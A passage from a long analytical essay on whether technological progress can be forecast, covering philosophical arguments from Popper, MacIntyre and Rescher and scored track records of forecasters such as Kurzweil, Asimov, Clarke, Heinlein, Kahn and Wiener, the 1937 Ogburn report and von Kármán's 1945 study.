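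Rescher uses Robert Millikan, a Nobel prizewinner in physics, to illustrate how badly experts forecast science. Responding to the chemist Frederick Soddy's speculations about atomic bombs, Millikan thought it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. The exchange is also a good example of something Rescher allows, that people can discuss what an invention would do before anyone knows how it would work. Soddy's book came out in 1920 (Rescher misdates it to 1950), thirteen years before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

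Sometimes even an invention's function cannot be predicted. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted that people would read the sequence of bases in DNA, because nobody had the concept of a DNA base. A forecaster then could have said only that people would one day learn why children resemble their parents, which is much vaguer and partly overlaps with DNA sequencing. Rescher argues more generally that many of the questions scientists will ask in the future cannot be posed today.

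A vaguer forecast is safer but less useful. Rescher gives the example of a tree that looks about 25 feet tall. He would be quite sure that its height was within 5 feet of that, virtually certain that it was within 10 feet, and absolutely sure that it was between an inch and a hundred yards. The forecast that people will someday move loads more easily is about as safe as the last estimate, and about as little use to an investor or a general.

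Being able to describe what an invention would do is no evidence that anyone will make it. Neither Popper nor MacIntyre shows that predicting immortality is incoherent, but a forecaster still needs a reason to believe that someone will achieve it.

### Performance figures, physical limits and the spread of inventions

Forecasting a performance figure takes even less new vocabulary. Someone in 1850 could have predicted that lamps would give ten times as much light for the same money without knowing anything about electric bulbs. Such a forecast may be possible even if, as a follower of Popper might object, the improvement depends on discoveries nobody can foresee. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A forecaster may be in a similar position if progress comes from many small improvements by many people, but is more like an insurer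 of a single house if it depends on one breakthrough.

People can also make predictions about mechanisms that nobody has conceived, if the predictions apply to all mechanisms. A physicist who trusts the conservation of energy can predict, without imagining any designs, that no engine will do work forever without a source of energy. Popper's argument doesn't rule out such a forecast. But the forecast is only as reliable as the law it rests on, and Rescher expects later scientists to overturn a good deal of present theory.

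Once an invention exists, or someone has clearly described it, predicting that it will spread requires no new concept. The prediction is still difficult, because whether a product sells is also affected by the three sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre lists besides radical innovation: decisions that people have not yet made, rivals who try to mislead one another, and accident. But MacIntyre says he has not claimed that these make prediction logically impossible.

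Morrison (1972) objected in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* that if MacIntyre's earlier work were right, there could never be any social science. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre leaves room for some. He counts the ways people schedule and coordinate their lives among the predictable parts of society, and a forecaster of railway traffic or telephone calls can use them.

### Whether probabilities escape the argument

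Most forecasters don't claim to know what will happen. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) notes that better prediction in the social sciences means rough forecasts that hold with a certain probability, and that nobody expects to predict exactly what a group will do on a given day. If a forecast is a probability, Popper's step 2 doesn't rule out all prediction, because a person can give something a 30% chance without knowing whether it will happen.

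MacIntyre's point about concepts still holds. People can only assign a probability to something they can describe, so before anyone had the idea of a wheel, nobody could give its invention even a 1% chance. But anyone could give a probability to "some method that none of us has thought of", just as people can give one to the "all other problems" branch of a fault tree without being able to list what belongs in it.

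The chance that an unknown method will work can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that one of the known methods will achieve some function by 2050. Let *u* be the chance that an unknown method will do it if all the known ones fail. The total chance is then 0.4 + 0.6*u*, which is 52% if *u* is 0.2 and 70% if *u* is 0.5. A forecaster who considers only the methods he can name in effect sets *u* to zero, which is a strong claim about inventions he knows nothing about.

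Nobody can measure *u* directly. Rescher compares undiscovered knowledge with undiscovered gold. Geologists can estimate how much gold remains because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody knows how much there is to know. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for *u*. A forecaster can still make a rough estimate by counting how often people solved similar problems in the past by methods that were unknown at the start. He has to assume that his problem resembles those, and he may be wrong.

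Popper's remark about tomorrow's knowledge also has a close counterpart in probability theory. Suppose an engineer gives a new engine a 30% chance of flying by December. A test on Friday will raise her estimate to 60% if the engine passes and lower it to 10% if it fails. For these numbers to be consistent, she must give the engine a 40% chance of passing, since 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30. If she expected Friday's result to raise her estimate on average, she should already have raised it. So she can't use Friday's knowledge today, as Popper said, but she knows the possible results and how far each would change her estimate.

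### What logic rules out

Nobody can fully describe a mechanism that depends on a concept no one has yet formed, or give a probability to that specific mechanism. This limit applies only when nobody has formed the concept, so it doesn't excuse a forecaster who is unaware of existing ideas. Professor Bickerton, for example, missed a rocket fuel that the rocket pioneers had already written about.

Logic does not prevent a forecaster from predicting, with or without a probability, that:

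- someone will achieve a function that he can describe, by some means or other, before a stated date
- a performance figure will reach a stated level
- engineers will get an idea that already exists to work, or the public will adopt it
- no device of any kind will break a well-tested physical law
- a method that nobody has yet thought of will do a certain job before any known method does

Any of these predictions can still be wrong, and only the results of past forecasts can show how often they are.

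## How past forecasts scored

Several researchers have checked old predictions about technology against what happened. They usually report a hit rate, the share of a forecaster's predictions that came true. This rate depends heavily on who does the scoring, as well as on the forecaster. Published hit rates for the American inventor Ray Kurzweil range from 7% to 86%.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

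In a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined how far to trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead. His main finding was that past forecasts provide very little evidence, because hardly anyone made them in a form others could check.

Some forecasts are clear enough to score easily, but others are too vague. A 1980 report projected that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was roughly 4% too high, and a scorer only has to decide whether that is close enough. A 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder to score. Muehlhauser points out that the internet's early users numbered in the thousands, and that millions and then billions followed, so the decade in which the forecast came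 true depends on what "wide" means. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the forecast is too vague for a scorer to tell whether that counts.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual number, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

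Few forecasters said how confident they were. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good result when they gave each a 50% chance but a bad one when they gave each 90%. Most old forecasts use words like "likely" and "possibly", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities.

Old forecasts also lack a measure of how difficult they were. Anyone can reach a high hit rate by making easy predictions, such as that the sun will rise. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his studies of political experts by giving them a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time, so Tetlock could compare the experts with that rate. Nobody can calculate such a rate for an old prediction of picture phones, because there is no list of the other things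 the forecaster might have predicted.

Tetlock's studies are better designed than any on technology, but most of his first published results covered forecasts of one to five years. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported on forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at judging which borders would move, and neither question is about an invention.

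Muehlhauser also doubts that many forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody who produced or paid for the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

### Three scores for Ray Kurzweil

The 86% figure comes from an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He wrote that Kurzweil had made 147 predictions since the 1990s, of which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Counting only the 115, the figure is 78%. The counts match those in a review of his own predictions that Kurzweil published in 2010, so his admirers were repeating his own assessment.

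The programmer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, as it stood when the article came out, and found that 7% of the predictions were accurate. Luu treats this list as the same 147 items that Kurzweil counted. The items may differ somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 79 percentage points.

*Assessing Kurzweil* split the predictions for 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements for volunteers to score. Each volunteer got the statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would not all skip the same ones. Nine of the 18 people who volunteered did the scoring, and they rated about as many statements true or weakly true as false or weakly false. The book's predictions for 2019 did much worse in a later project. Judges rated 52% of them outright false, and the false and weakly false ones outnumbered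 the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

Scorers of Kurzweil's predictions differed over how much credit to give a near miss. The products he predicted often existed but had few users, or arrived some years late, and a generous scorer can call either a success. The scorers also differed in how they counted predictions. A sentence that names three features of a future computer can count as one prediction or three, and splitting it changes the hit rate if only two of the features appeared.

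People tend to underestimate exponential growth, but Kurzweil saw it in places where it wasn't happening. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu notes that the real increase in the United States was about 0.2 years per year, and that growth had been nearly linear for decades. Kurzweil also got mechanisms wrong. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 pointed to his prediction that computer chips would be made from carbon nanotubes by 2019, when the industry was still using silicon.

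In a 1964 newspaper article, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov described an imaginary visit to the World's Fair of 2014. His predictions have had mixed reviews. In 2014, NPR called them "right on" and Business Insider called them "spot on", but Vice quoted both verdicts and rejected them. Scientific American (2014) judged that he had found the technology fairly easy to foresee and human nature much harder.

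### Larger collections

A few researchers have scored hundreds of forecasts by many people, which at least keeps one unusual forecaster from skewing the result. In 1976 the historian George Wise published a study of some 1,500 predictions about technology that Americans had made between 1890 and 1940. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical experts did at best slightly better than other people, and predictions about a technology's effects were right less often than predictions about the technology itself.

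In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright studied the list in 2002, and his judges found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the share as about 45%.

In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues published an analysis of 300 technology forecasts that their firm had collected for the US Department of Defense. Forecasts that used numerical methods were more accurate than those that relied on opinion, and forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones. Muehlhauser then commissioned the same firm to study only long-range forecasts, including some on subjects other than technology.

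*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resources and population, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It judged 761 of them specific enough to check and was able to check 435. It counted a forecast as a success if the timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 was a success if it happened between 1997 and 2003.

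Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and that forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Every method did better than an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, was not convinced by the way it modelled such a guess.

Two of the other findings are weaker than they look. Mullins reports that forecasts of more than 20 years were no less accurate than forecasts of 10 years. But the 30% rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a fifty-year forecast a window of thirty, so the longer forecast has a much easier test. She also reports that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. But this comparison leaves out predicted events that still haven't happened, because they have no date to compare with the forecast.

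In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts that various writers had made in the 1990s about military technology around 2020. Their expert assessors gave the forecasts an average accuracy of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, by far the best result for any large collection of forecasts.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise, 1976 | About 1,500 American predictions from 1890–1940 | Up to several decades | The researcher | Under half fulfilled or in progress |
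| Albright, 2002 | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | A panel | Under half right and on time |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | 300 technology forecasts | Short to over 10 years | The firm's analysts | Numerical methods and short horizons did best |
| Mullins, 2018 | 435 forecasts in six fields | 10 years or more | The same firm's analysts | Trend methods beat expert opinion |
| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | Military technology forecasts from the 1990s | 20–30 years | Expert assessors | Average accuracy 0.76 |
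| *Assessing Kurzweil* | 172 statements from one book | 10 years | 9 volunteers | About as many true as false |

Ranking these forecasters by their results would be a mistake, because they predicted different kinds of things. Kahn and Wiener were trying to name innovations, while many of the forecasts that Mullins checked were figures for population or energy use. Next decade's population is easier to predict than a new machine because most of the people who will be counted are already alive.

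The studies also scored forecasts differently. When assessors give part marks, an average accuracy of 0.76 can include many half-right forecasts, so it does not mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. Wise counted predictions that were still "in progress" along with those already fulfilled, but Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. Kahn and Wiener would have scored higher if those judges had also accepted innovations that were on the way.

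Unscored forecasts could affect the results as much as the scoring rules do. Mullins gave no verdict on 43% of the forecasts specific enough to check, because the analysts ran out of time or could not find good enough records. Finding out when something happened is usually easier than proving it never did, so the unscored forecasts may well have failed more often than the ones she scored.

### Computing and other fields

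The most consistent result is that forecasters did better on computing than on other kinds of technology. Albright's judges found about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communications correct, but less than half of those in other fields. If a fifth of the predictions were about computing, the rest would have to average only about 36% correct for the overall figure to be 45%.

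Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military forecasts. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information did much better than those about technologies meant to have a physical effect, such as weapons. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data. Albright attributed the accuracy of computing forecasts to components that had been getting cheaper and better at a steady rate.

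In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Arthur C. Clarke expected students to write their papers on computers and send them to professors, who would return them marked the same way. This came true long before 2019. He also expected ordinary airline passengers to travel at twice the speed of sound. Concorde was already carrying passengers at that speed when he wrote, but it stopped flying in 2003, so this prediction was further from true in 2019 than when he made it.

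Agreement among the three studies strengthens the finding, but the studies are not fully independent. All three cover roughly the last third of the twentieth century and the years just after it, when computing improved faster than almost anything else. A study of forecasts made in 1900 might have found the same advantage for electricity. Kurzweil's forecasts also scored poorly even though he wrote mainly about computers and what people would do with them. Steady improvement in chips made it likely that computers would become far more powerful, but not that a particular product would be in daily use by 2019.

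### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and then its co-chief executive, wanted a fairer test of whether thoughtful people can see far ahead. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that nobody can predict such things. Well-known forecasters are a poor sample because some became well known by being right. So Karnofsky looked for people who had made many predictions but were famous for something else, and chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century: Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

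Holden Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, for predictions. They marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and sorted it by whether it concerned only what technology could do or also its effects on the economy or culture.

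The figures below are Karnofsky's for predictions looking 30 years or more ahead. They exclude ambiguous cases, and the bottom row is the sum of the other three.

| Writer | All predictions right | Technology alone | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
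| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 25 of 62 (40%) |

There were 69 ambiguous predictions. If they all count as failures, the overall hit rate falls from 44% to 37%.

In the 1964 article, Asimov correctly predicted phones with screens on which people could study documents and read passages from books. He was also right that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in the works. But he also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, and that a transparent cube would show ballet in three dimensions. Clarke expected satellites to let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but he also expected factories to use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before 2000.

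All three writers did better on what technology could do than on how it would affect the economy or culture. In the table, predictions about technology alone have a hit rate of 51%, compared with 35% for the rest. Wise had found the same pattern in much older predictions.

Individual scoring decisions are often debatable. In 1960 Clarke wrote that machines might one day build solid objects in three dimensions "from the atoms upwards". Arb scored this as a correct prediction of 3D printing. But 3D printers squeeze out melted plastic or fuse powder rather than arrange atoms, so Clarke got credit for the function even though his mechanism was wrong. In the same book he said that surgeons would one day operate on patients a world away. Arb marked that wrong because remote surgery is "rare and dodgy", although surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in France in 2001. The surgery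 prediction would have counted as correct under the standard Arb applied to 3D printing.

Clarke gave no date for either prediction. Most predictions in the collection had none, and Arb usually used the same author's average horizon instead, which gave a deadline of 1997 for these two. In effect, the researchers set some of the deadlines themselves.

Arb also meant to exclude fiction, but some got in through Clarke's 1986 book, which mixes forecasts with invented scenes. One entry is a joke in which his word processor interrupts him to complain that he has overused a phrase. Arb recorded it as a prediction that AI would be able to criticise writing, and marked it ambiguous.

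Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Arb's researchers marked him wrong, and a reader objected that the first satellite went up eight years later. The researchers replied that Heinlein meant ordinary people retiring to the Moon, which the surrounding passage supports. After another complaint, they changed the mark for his forecast that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. They had marked it correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. Arb paid readers for corrections and published the changes, so its scores are easier to check than most.

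In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage used AI models to repeat part of Arb's work, covering one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's researchers had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found 15, of which 10 matched Arb's, and it gave 7 of those 10 the same mark as Arb had. Its marks were generally harsher. Spicer adjusted his instructions a few times to bring them closer to Arb's, so two fully independent scorers might agree less often. With ten predictions to compare, the trial gives only a rough idea of how much the marks depend on the marker.

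### Predictions with no trend behind them

Most of these predictions were about better versions of things that already existed. Arb's difficulty scale comes closer to measuring how well people foresee radically new technologies. It has five levels:

1. The prediction was already common knowledge.
2. Experts already agreed on it.
3. It was speculative but continued a trend.
4. It was "above trend, or oddly detailed".
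5. It was "prescient, no trend to go off".

Level 5 is the relevant level here, but hardly any predictions reached it. According to a note in Arb's data on Clarke, who made most of the predictions, only three were rated 5, so Arb groups them with level 4. Karnofsky's published results also combine the two levels. Three predictions are too few to support a hit rate, because a forecaster who is right 37% of the time would still get three out of three about once in twenty attempts.

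The three writers got 25 of their 62 difficult predictions (levels 4 and 5) right, or 40%, which is surprisingly close to the 45% they scored on easier ones. Asimov and Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the easier ones, but Heinlein did badly enough to pull the total down. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that two of the three writers could predict departures from the trends of their day about as well as continuations of them.

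The difficulty ratings may be biased, because the scorers knew how each prediction had turned out when they rated it, and the label "prescient" doesn't suit a prediction that failed. Clarke's failures include a fusion-powered ship that would reach Mars in nine days and artificial memories fed straight into the brain. Arb rated both at level 2, the level for things that experts already agreed on, and rated an "antideath hormone therapy" at level 1. These were some of his boldest predictions, and leaving them out of the difficult group makes his record in that group look better. Moving ten such failures up to level 4 would lower his hit rate on difficult predictions from 58% to 41%.

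Some of the successes were also less difficult than their rating suggests. In a level 4 prediction from 1986, Clarke described a car with electronically controlled suspension that would be stiff on the motorway and softer over potholes. Toyota had begun selling a car with electronically adjusted suspension three years earlier. Karnofsky disagreed with some of the ratings. He was impressed by Clarke's prediction about satellites and instant contact, and thought Arb was wrong to lower it to level 3.

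Even if every rating were correct, level 4 would include more than radically new technologies. It also covers "oddly detailed" predictions about known devices, and Asimov's phone with a reading screen combined two machines that his readers already had at home. So the 40% is a hit rate for surprising predictions in general. The rate for machines that work on new principles could be much lower, but nobody has scored enough predictions about them to find out.

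### "Fine" or "poor"

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' track record looks "fine". He thought Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein "pretty unserious and inaccurate". Luu scored a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and found their records poor. Their accuracy ranged from 3% for Michio Kaku, a physicist who writes popular books, to 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Luu could not score several others on the list because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

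Part of the disagreement is about who belongs in the sample. Karnofsky chose three writers by looking up a phrase, so he did not pick them for their accuracy. But readers may still remember Asimov and Clarke partly because their imagined futures aged well, and may have forgotten authors whose futures came to seem silly. Asimov also wrote a lot of popular science and often spoke in public about the future, which makes him something of a professional. Luu's list has a different bias, because futurists can become famous by being exciting without being right.

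People who score past forecasts can get the result they want by choosing which forecasters to score. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, an online discussion about which thinkers to score next, one reader was tempted to nominate Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, but admitted that this was only because he disagreed with Marcus and expected Marcus's record to look bad.

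Luu found that none of the futurists on Wikipedia's list had a good record, so he added people he remembered as accurate, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge was right half the time. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. His record shows good judgement about other people's claims, but it doesn't show that he can foresee a new technology.

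Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both Karnofsky and Luu assess, and they disagree about his record. Karnofsky relied on the volunteers' ratings and called the record "something between 'mediocre' and 'fine'", too aggressive but with some notable successes. Luu scored the predictions himself and found 7% accuracy. He also objects to Kurzweil's method, because Kurzweil kept applying the same idea about accelerating growth after it had failed.

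Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether people who think about the distant future are clueless. For that purpose, getting nearly half of a set of detailed, non-obvious predictions right is a respectable result. Luu wants to know which forecasting methods deserve trust today, so a 44% hit rate is of little help to him unless somebody can tell in advance which predictions will be right. He found that the accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth and learned from their errors, while the inaccurate ones applied one big idea to everything.

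Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called "very likely". Muehlhauser took this to mean a probability of 90% to 95% and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their score is 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave every innovation a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

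Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but does not think this makes their ideas worthless. If Kahn and Wiener had given each innovation on the same list a 45% chance, their score would have been just under 0.25. The list would have been useful to a reader in 1967 as a set of possibilities to prepare for, but a reader who invested in all 100 as near certainties would have lost a lot of money.

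Karnofsky argues that even a record like Heinlein's would be "good enough" to take the idea of a most important century seriously. He adds that current AI forecasts involve much more work than a novelist's guesses, including surveys of researchers and explicit probabilities. The extra work may well help, but the old studies don't confirm this, since Kahn and Wiener were careful professionals and scored about the same as Asimov. The AI forecasts are also far more ambitious than predicting a phone with a screen. Karnofsky's hypothesis involves machines that take over scientific research and speed up all other invention. Whether the hit rate is 7% or 44%, it comes mostly from forecasts about phones, rockets and household gadgets, so it is weak evidence about a claim that large.

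## Important technologies that forecasts left out

A hit rate measures only the predictions a forecaster made. Someone who made ten predictions in 1930, got eight right and never mentioned computers would still score 80%. The hit rates of forecasters such as Kurzweil, Asimov, Kahn and Wiener therefore cannot show whether they anticipated the technologies that later mattered most.

### Hit rate and coverage

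Coverage is the share of a period's important technologies that the forecaster named, so it is lower when the forecaster left out more of them.

A forecaster's hit rate and coverage can differ widely. Suppose 20 technologies become important over thirty years. A cautious forecaster makes 10 predictions and 9 come true, but only 4 of those are among the 20, so her hit rate is 90% and her coverage is 20%. A bolder forecaster makes 60 predictions and 18 come true, of which 15 are among the 20, so his hit rate is 30% and his coverage is 75%. The cautious forecaster would be more useful to an investor who can afford only a few projects, and the bolder one to a general who wants to avoid surprises.

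Forecasters can raise their coverage just by making a very long list, so coverage means little without the hit rate. Low coverage is also harder to notice than a low hit rate, because readers of a list of coming inventions may overlook what is missing, as people did with the incomplete fault trees.

### The 1937 report

In 1937 the National Resources Committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy, Including the Social Implications of New Inventions*. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the report ran to 450,000 words, and President Franklin Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise that summer. The sociologist William Ogburn, who directed the work, thought governments had suffered by failing to foresee inventions such as the car. Highways, for instance, were too narrow.

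The committee wanted planners to start studying 13 inventions immediately. A newspaper article of the time, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, lists them all:

| Invention | State in 1937 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Working prototypes | Took over the American cotton harvest |
| Air conditioning | In cinemas and factories | Standard in American homes |
| Plastics | On sale | In almost every manufactured product |
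| Photoelectric cell | On sale | Automatic doors, scanners, light sensors |
| Synthetic rubber | On sale in small amounts | Overtook natural rubber |
| Television | Public broadcasts in London | In nearly every home |
| Facsimile transmission | Newspapers sent photographs by it | Common in offices by the 1980s, then declined |
| Cotton-like and wool-like fibres from cellulose | On sale | Lost ground to nylon and polyester |
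| Automobile trailer | On sale | Holiday caravans and mobile homes |
| Steep-flight aircraft | Autogiros and early helicopters flying | Helicopters, for special purposes |
| Prefabricated houses | On sale | A small share of American homes |
| Petrol from coal | German factories made it | Important in wartime Germany and in South Africa |
| Tray agriculture (growing plants without soil) | Small-scale growing | Mostly greenhouse crops |

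All 13 inventions already existed in some form, so the committee was picking out ones that might spread, not predicting new ones. The first six in the table (46%) clearly became important. The next four succeeded on a smaller scale or for a limited time, and including them raises the share to 77%. Neither figure is quite a hit rate, because the committee asked planners to study these inventions and did not promise that all of them would succeed.

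Ogburn was best at foreseeing the consequences of new technologies. He asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus labour into northern and western cities, and he warned that the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic. About five million Black southerners left the region between 1940 and 1970. Many left before the machines were common, so the cotton picker was only one cause, but Ogburn had identified the right problem. However, he raised the migration only as a question, and the committee wrote that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities within a generation, so neither forecast could be proved wrong.

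The report's list of 13 technologies doesn't include nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines or computers, and critics often say that the report missed them. But the report is 450,000 words long and may discuss some of them outside the list.

The criticism about computers needs qualification. The newspaper article calls the electron tube the greatest invention of the twentieth century and lists reading and mathematical calculation among the possible uses of its photoelectric form. The first electronic computers, built in the 1940s, did their arithmetic with electron tubes. The article therefore names the right kind of component and one of its later uses in computers, but it does not describe a general-purpose machine that follows stored instructions.

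The five also differ in how much anyone could have known about them in 1937:

- **Antibiotics.** Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in a scientific journal in 1929, but nobody had yet turned it into a usable drug.
- **Jet engines.** Frank Whittle had patented a design in Britain, and he first ran an engine in April 1937, two months before the report's date.
- **Computers.** Charles Babbage had designed a mechanical general-purpose computer a century earlier, and Alan Turing had just published the theory of such machines.
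- **Radar.** Engineers in several countries had detected aircraft by radio, but their governments kept the work secret.
- **Nuclear energy.** Scientists had speculated about it for decades, but nobody discovered fission until December 1938.

Of the five omitted technologies, only nuclear energy depended on a discovery that nobody had yet made. Popper's argument that we cannot predict future knowledge therefore excuses at most one of the omissions. Missing radar was also excusable because it was secret, but a committee that read widely enough could have found the other three.

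The committee had a reason to concentrate on existing inventions. It had studied 19 inventions voted the most useful among those introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use another 12, for a total of 50. If that pattern held, almost anything important by 1987 would have existed as a model or a patent in 1937.

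A planner who relied on this average would have expected decades of warning, but jet fighters were in combat seven years after Whittle's first test, and the atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. The war sped up both projects, which an average based on peacetime inventions could not account for. The committee proposed a partial remedy, a permanent board to keep looking for new inventions. Such a board could have added jet engines and penicillin to the list within a few years.

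### Toward New Horizons

In 1944 General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to study what science would make possible in air power over the coming decades. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988), an official Air Force history, describes how von Kármán recruited about thirty experts and toured laboratories in Europe, including a secret German institute in a forest near Braunschweig. The study produced *Toward New Horizons* (1945), which Daso, in *New World Vistas*, calls the first technology forecast in military history. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it was arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting.

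Von Kármán gave his main conclusions in an interim volume, *Where We Stand*, which he delivered on 22 August 1945. He expected:

- aircraft that flew far faster than sound
- unmanned weapons that could reach targets several thousand miles away
- small amounts of explosive that could destroy several square miles
- target-seeking missiles that would defeat the aircraft of 1945
- that only extremely fast aircraft or missiles would get past such defences
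- perfect communication between fighter command and every aircraft
- navigation, landing and target-finding in any weather
- airborne forces that could strike distant places and receive their supplies by air

The prediction about explosives had come true sixteen days earlier, at Hiroshima. The one about getting past defences was wrong. The F-117 and the B-2, two American aircraft designed to get past them, fly slower than sound and rely on reflecting very little radar. The other six predictions came true, at least roughly, although communication never became perfect. Excluding the one about explosives, six out of seven predictions were right, or 86%.

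Von Kármán's list had an excellent hit rate, but little on it was radically new in 1945. Germany had already fired V-2 rockets at London, and its engineers had done calculations for a transoceanic missile. Jet aircraft and radar were in service. Von Kármán's achievement was to take these devices seriously, which Vannevar Bush failed to do with long-range rockets later that year.

Some of von Kármán's correct forecasts were less accurate about how the technology would work or why it would be useful. Gorn writes that the German experiments had shown winged missiles to be better than ones with only fins, but the long-range missiles that both superpowers came to rely on have no wings. Von Kármán also recommended research on tailless aircraft because they promised longer range and suited very high speeds. The B-2 is tailless, but one of the main advantages of its shape is that it is hard to detect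 on radar.

Von Kármán was too hopeful about nuclear-powered aircraft. He recognised that engineers would first have to solve serious heat and corrosion problems, but thought solving them would remove all limits on range. The United States spent about a billion dollars on the idea before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961, and no aircraft ever flew under nuclear power.

Satellites and computers are missing from the eight predictions. The full study contained 32 papers, in volumes on subjects such as aerodynamics, fuels, guided missiles, radar, weather and aviation medicine. No volume title mentions satellites or computers, although a paper could discuss them. Within fifteen years, the Air Force was using computers to direct air defences and helping to run spy satellites. In 1957 and 1958, it also brought together hundreds of scientists to forecast, among other things, the military uses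 of space.

*Toward New Horizons* was also a plan. Von Kármán recommended spending 5% of the annual wartime budget on research. He expected the peacetime budget to be 15% to 20% of the wartime one, so research would take between a quarter and a third of peacetime spending. The Air Force set up the permanent scientific board and the research command that he wanted. A forecast that guides research spending can help make its own predictions come true, which raises its hit rate but does not help the technologies it leaves out.

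### The RAND survey of 1964

In group forecasts like von Kármán's, one forceful person can sway everyone else, according to the National Research Council. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to prevent this. Experts answer questionnaires separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the method on panels covering science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The science panel worked in four rounds:

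1. Panellists listed inventions and breakthroughs that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. The researchers condensed the answers to 49 items.
2. Panellists estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. From these estimates the researchers worked out the year by which each person gave it a 50% chance, and took the median.
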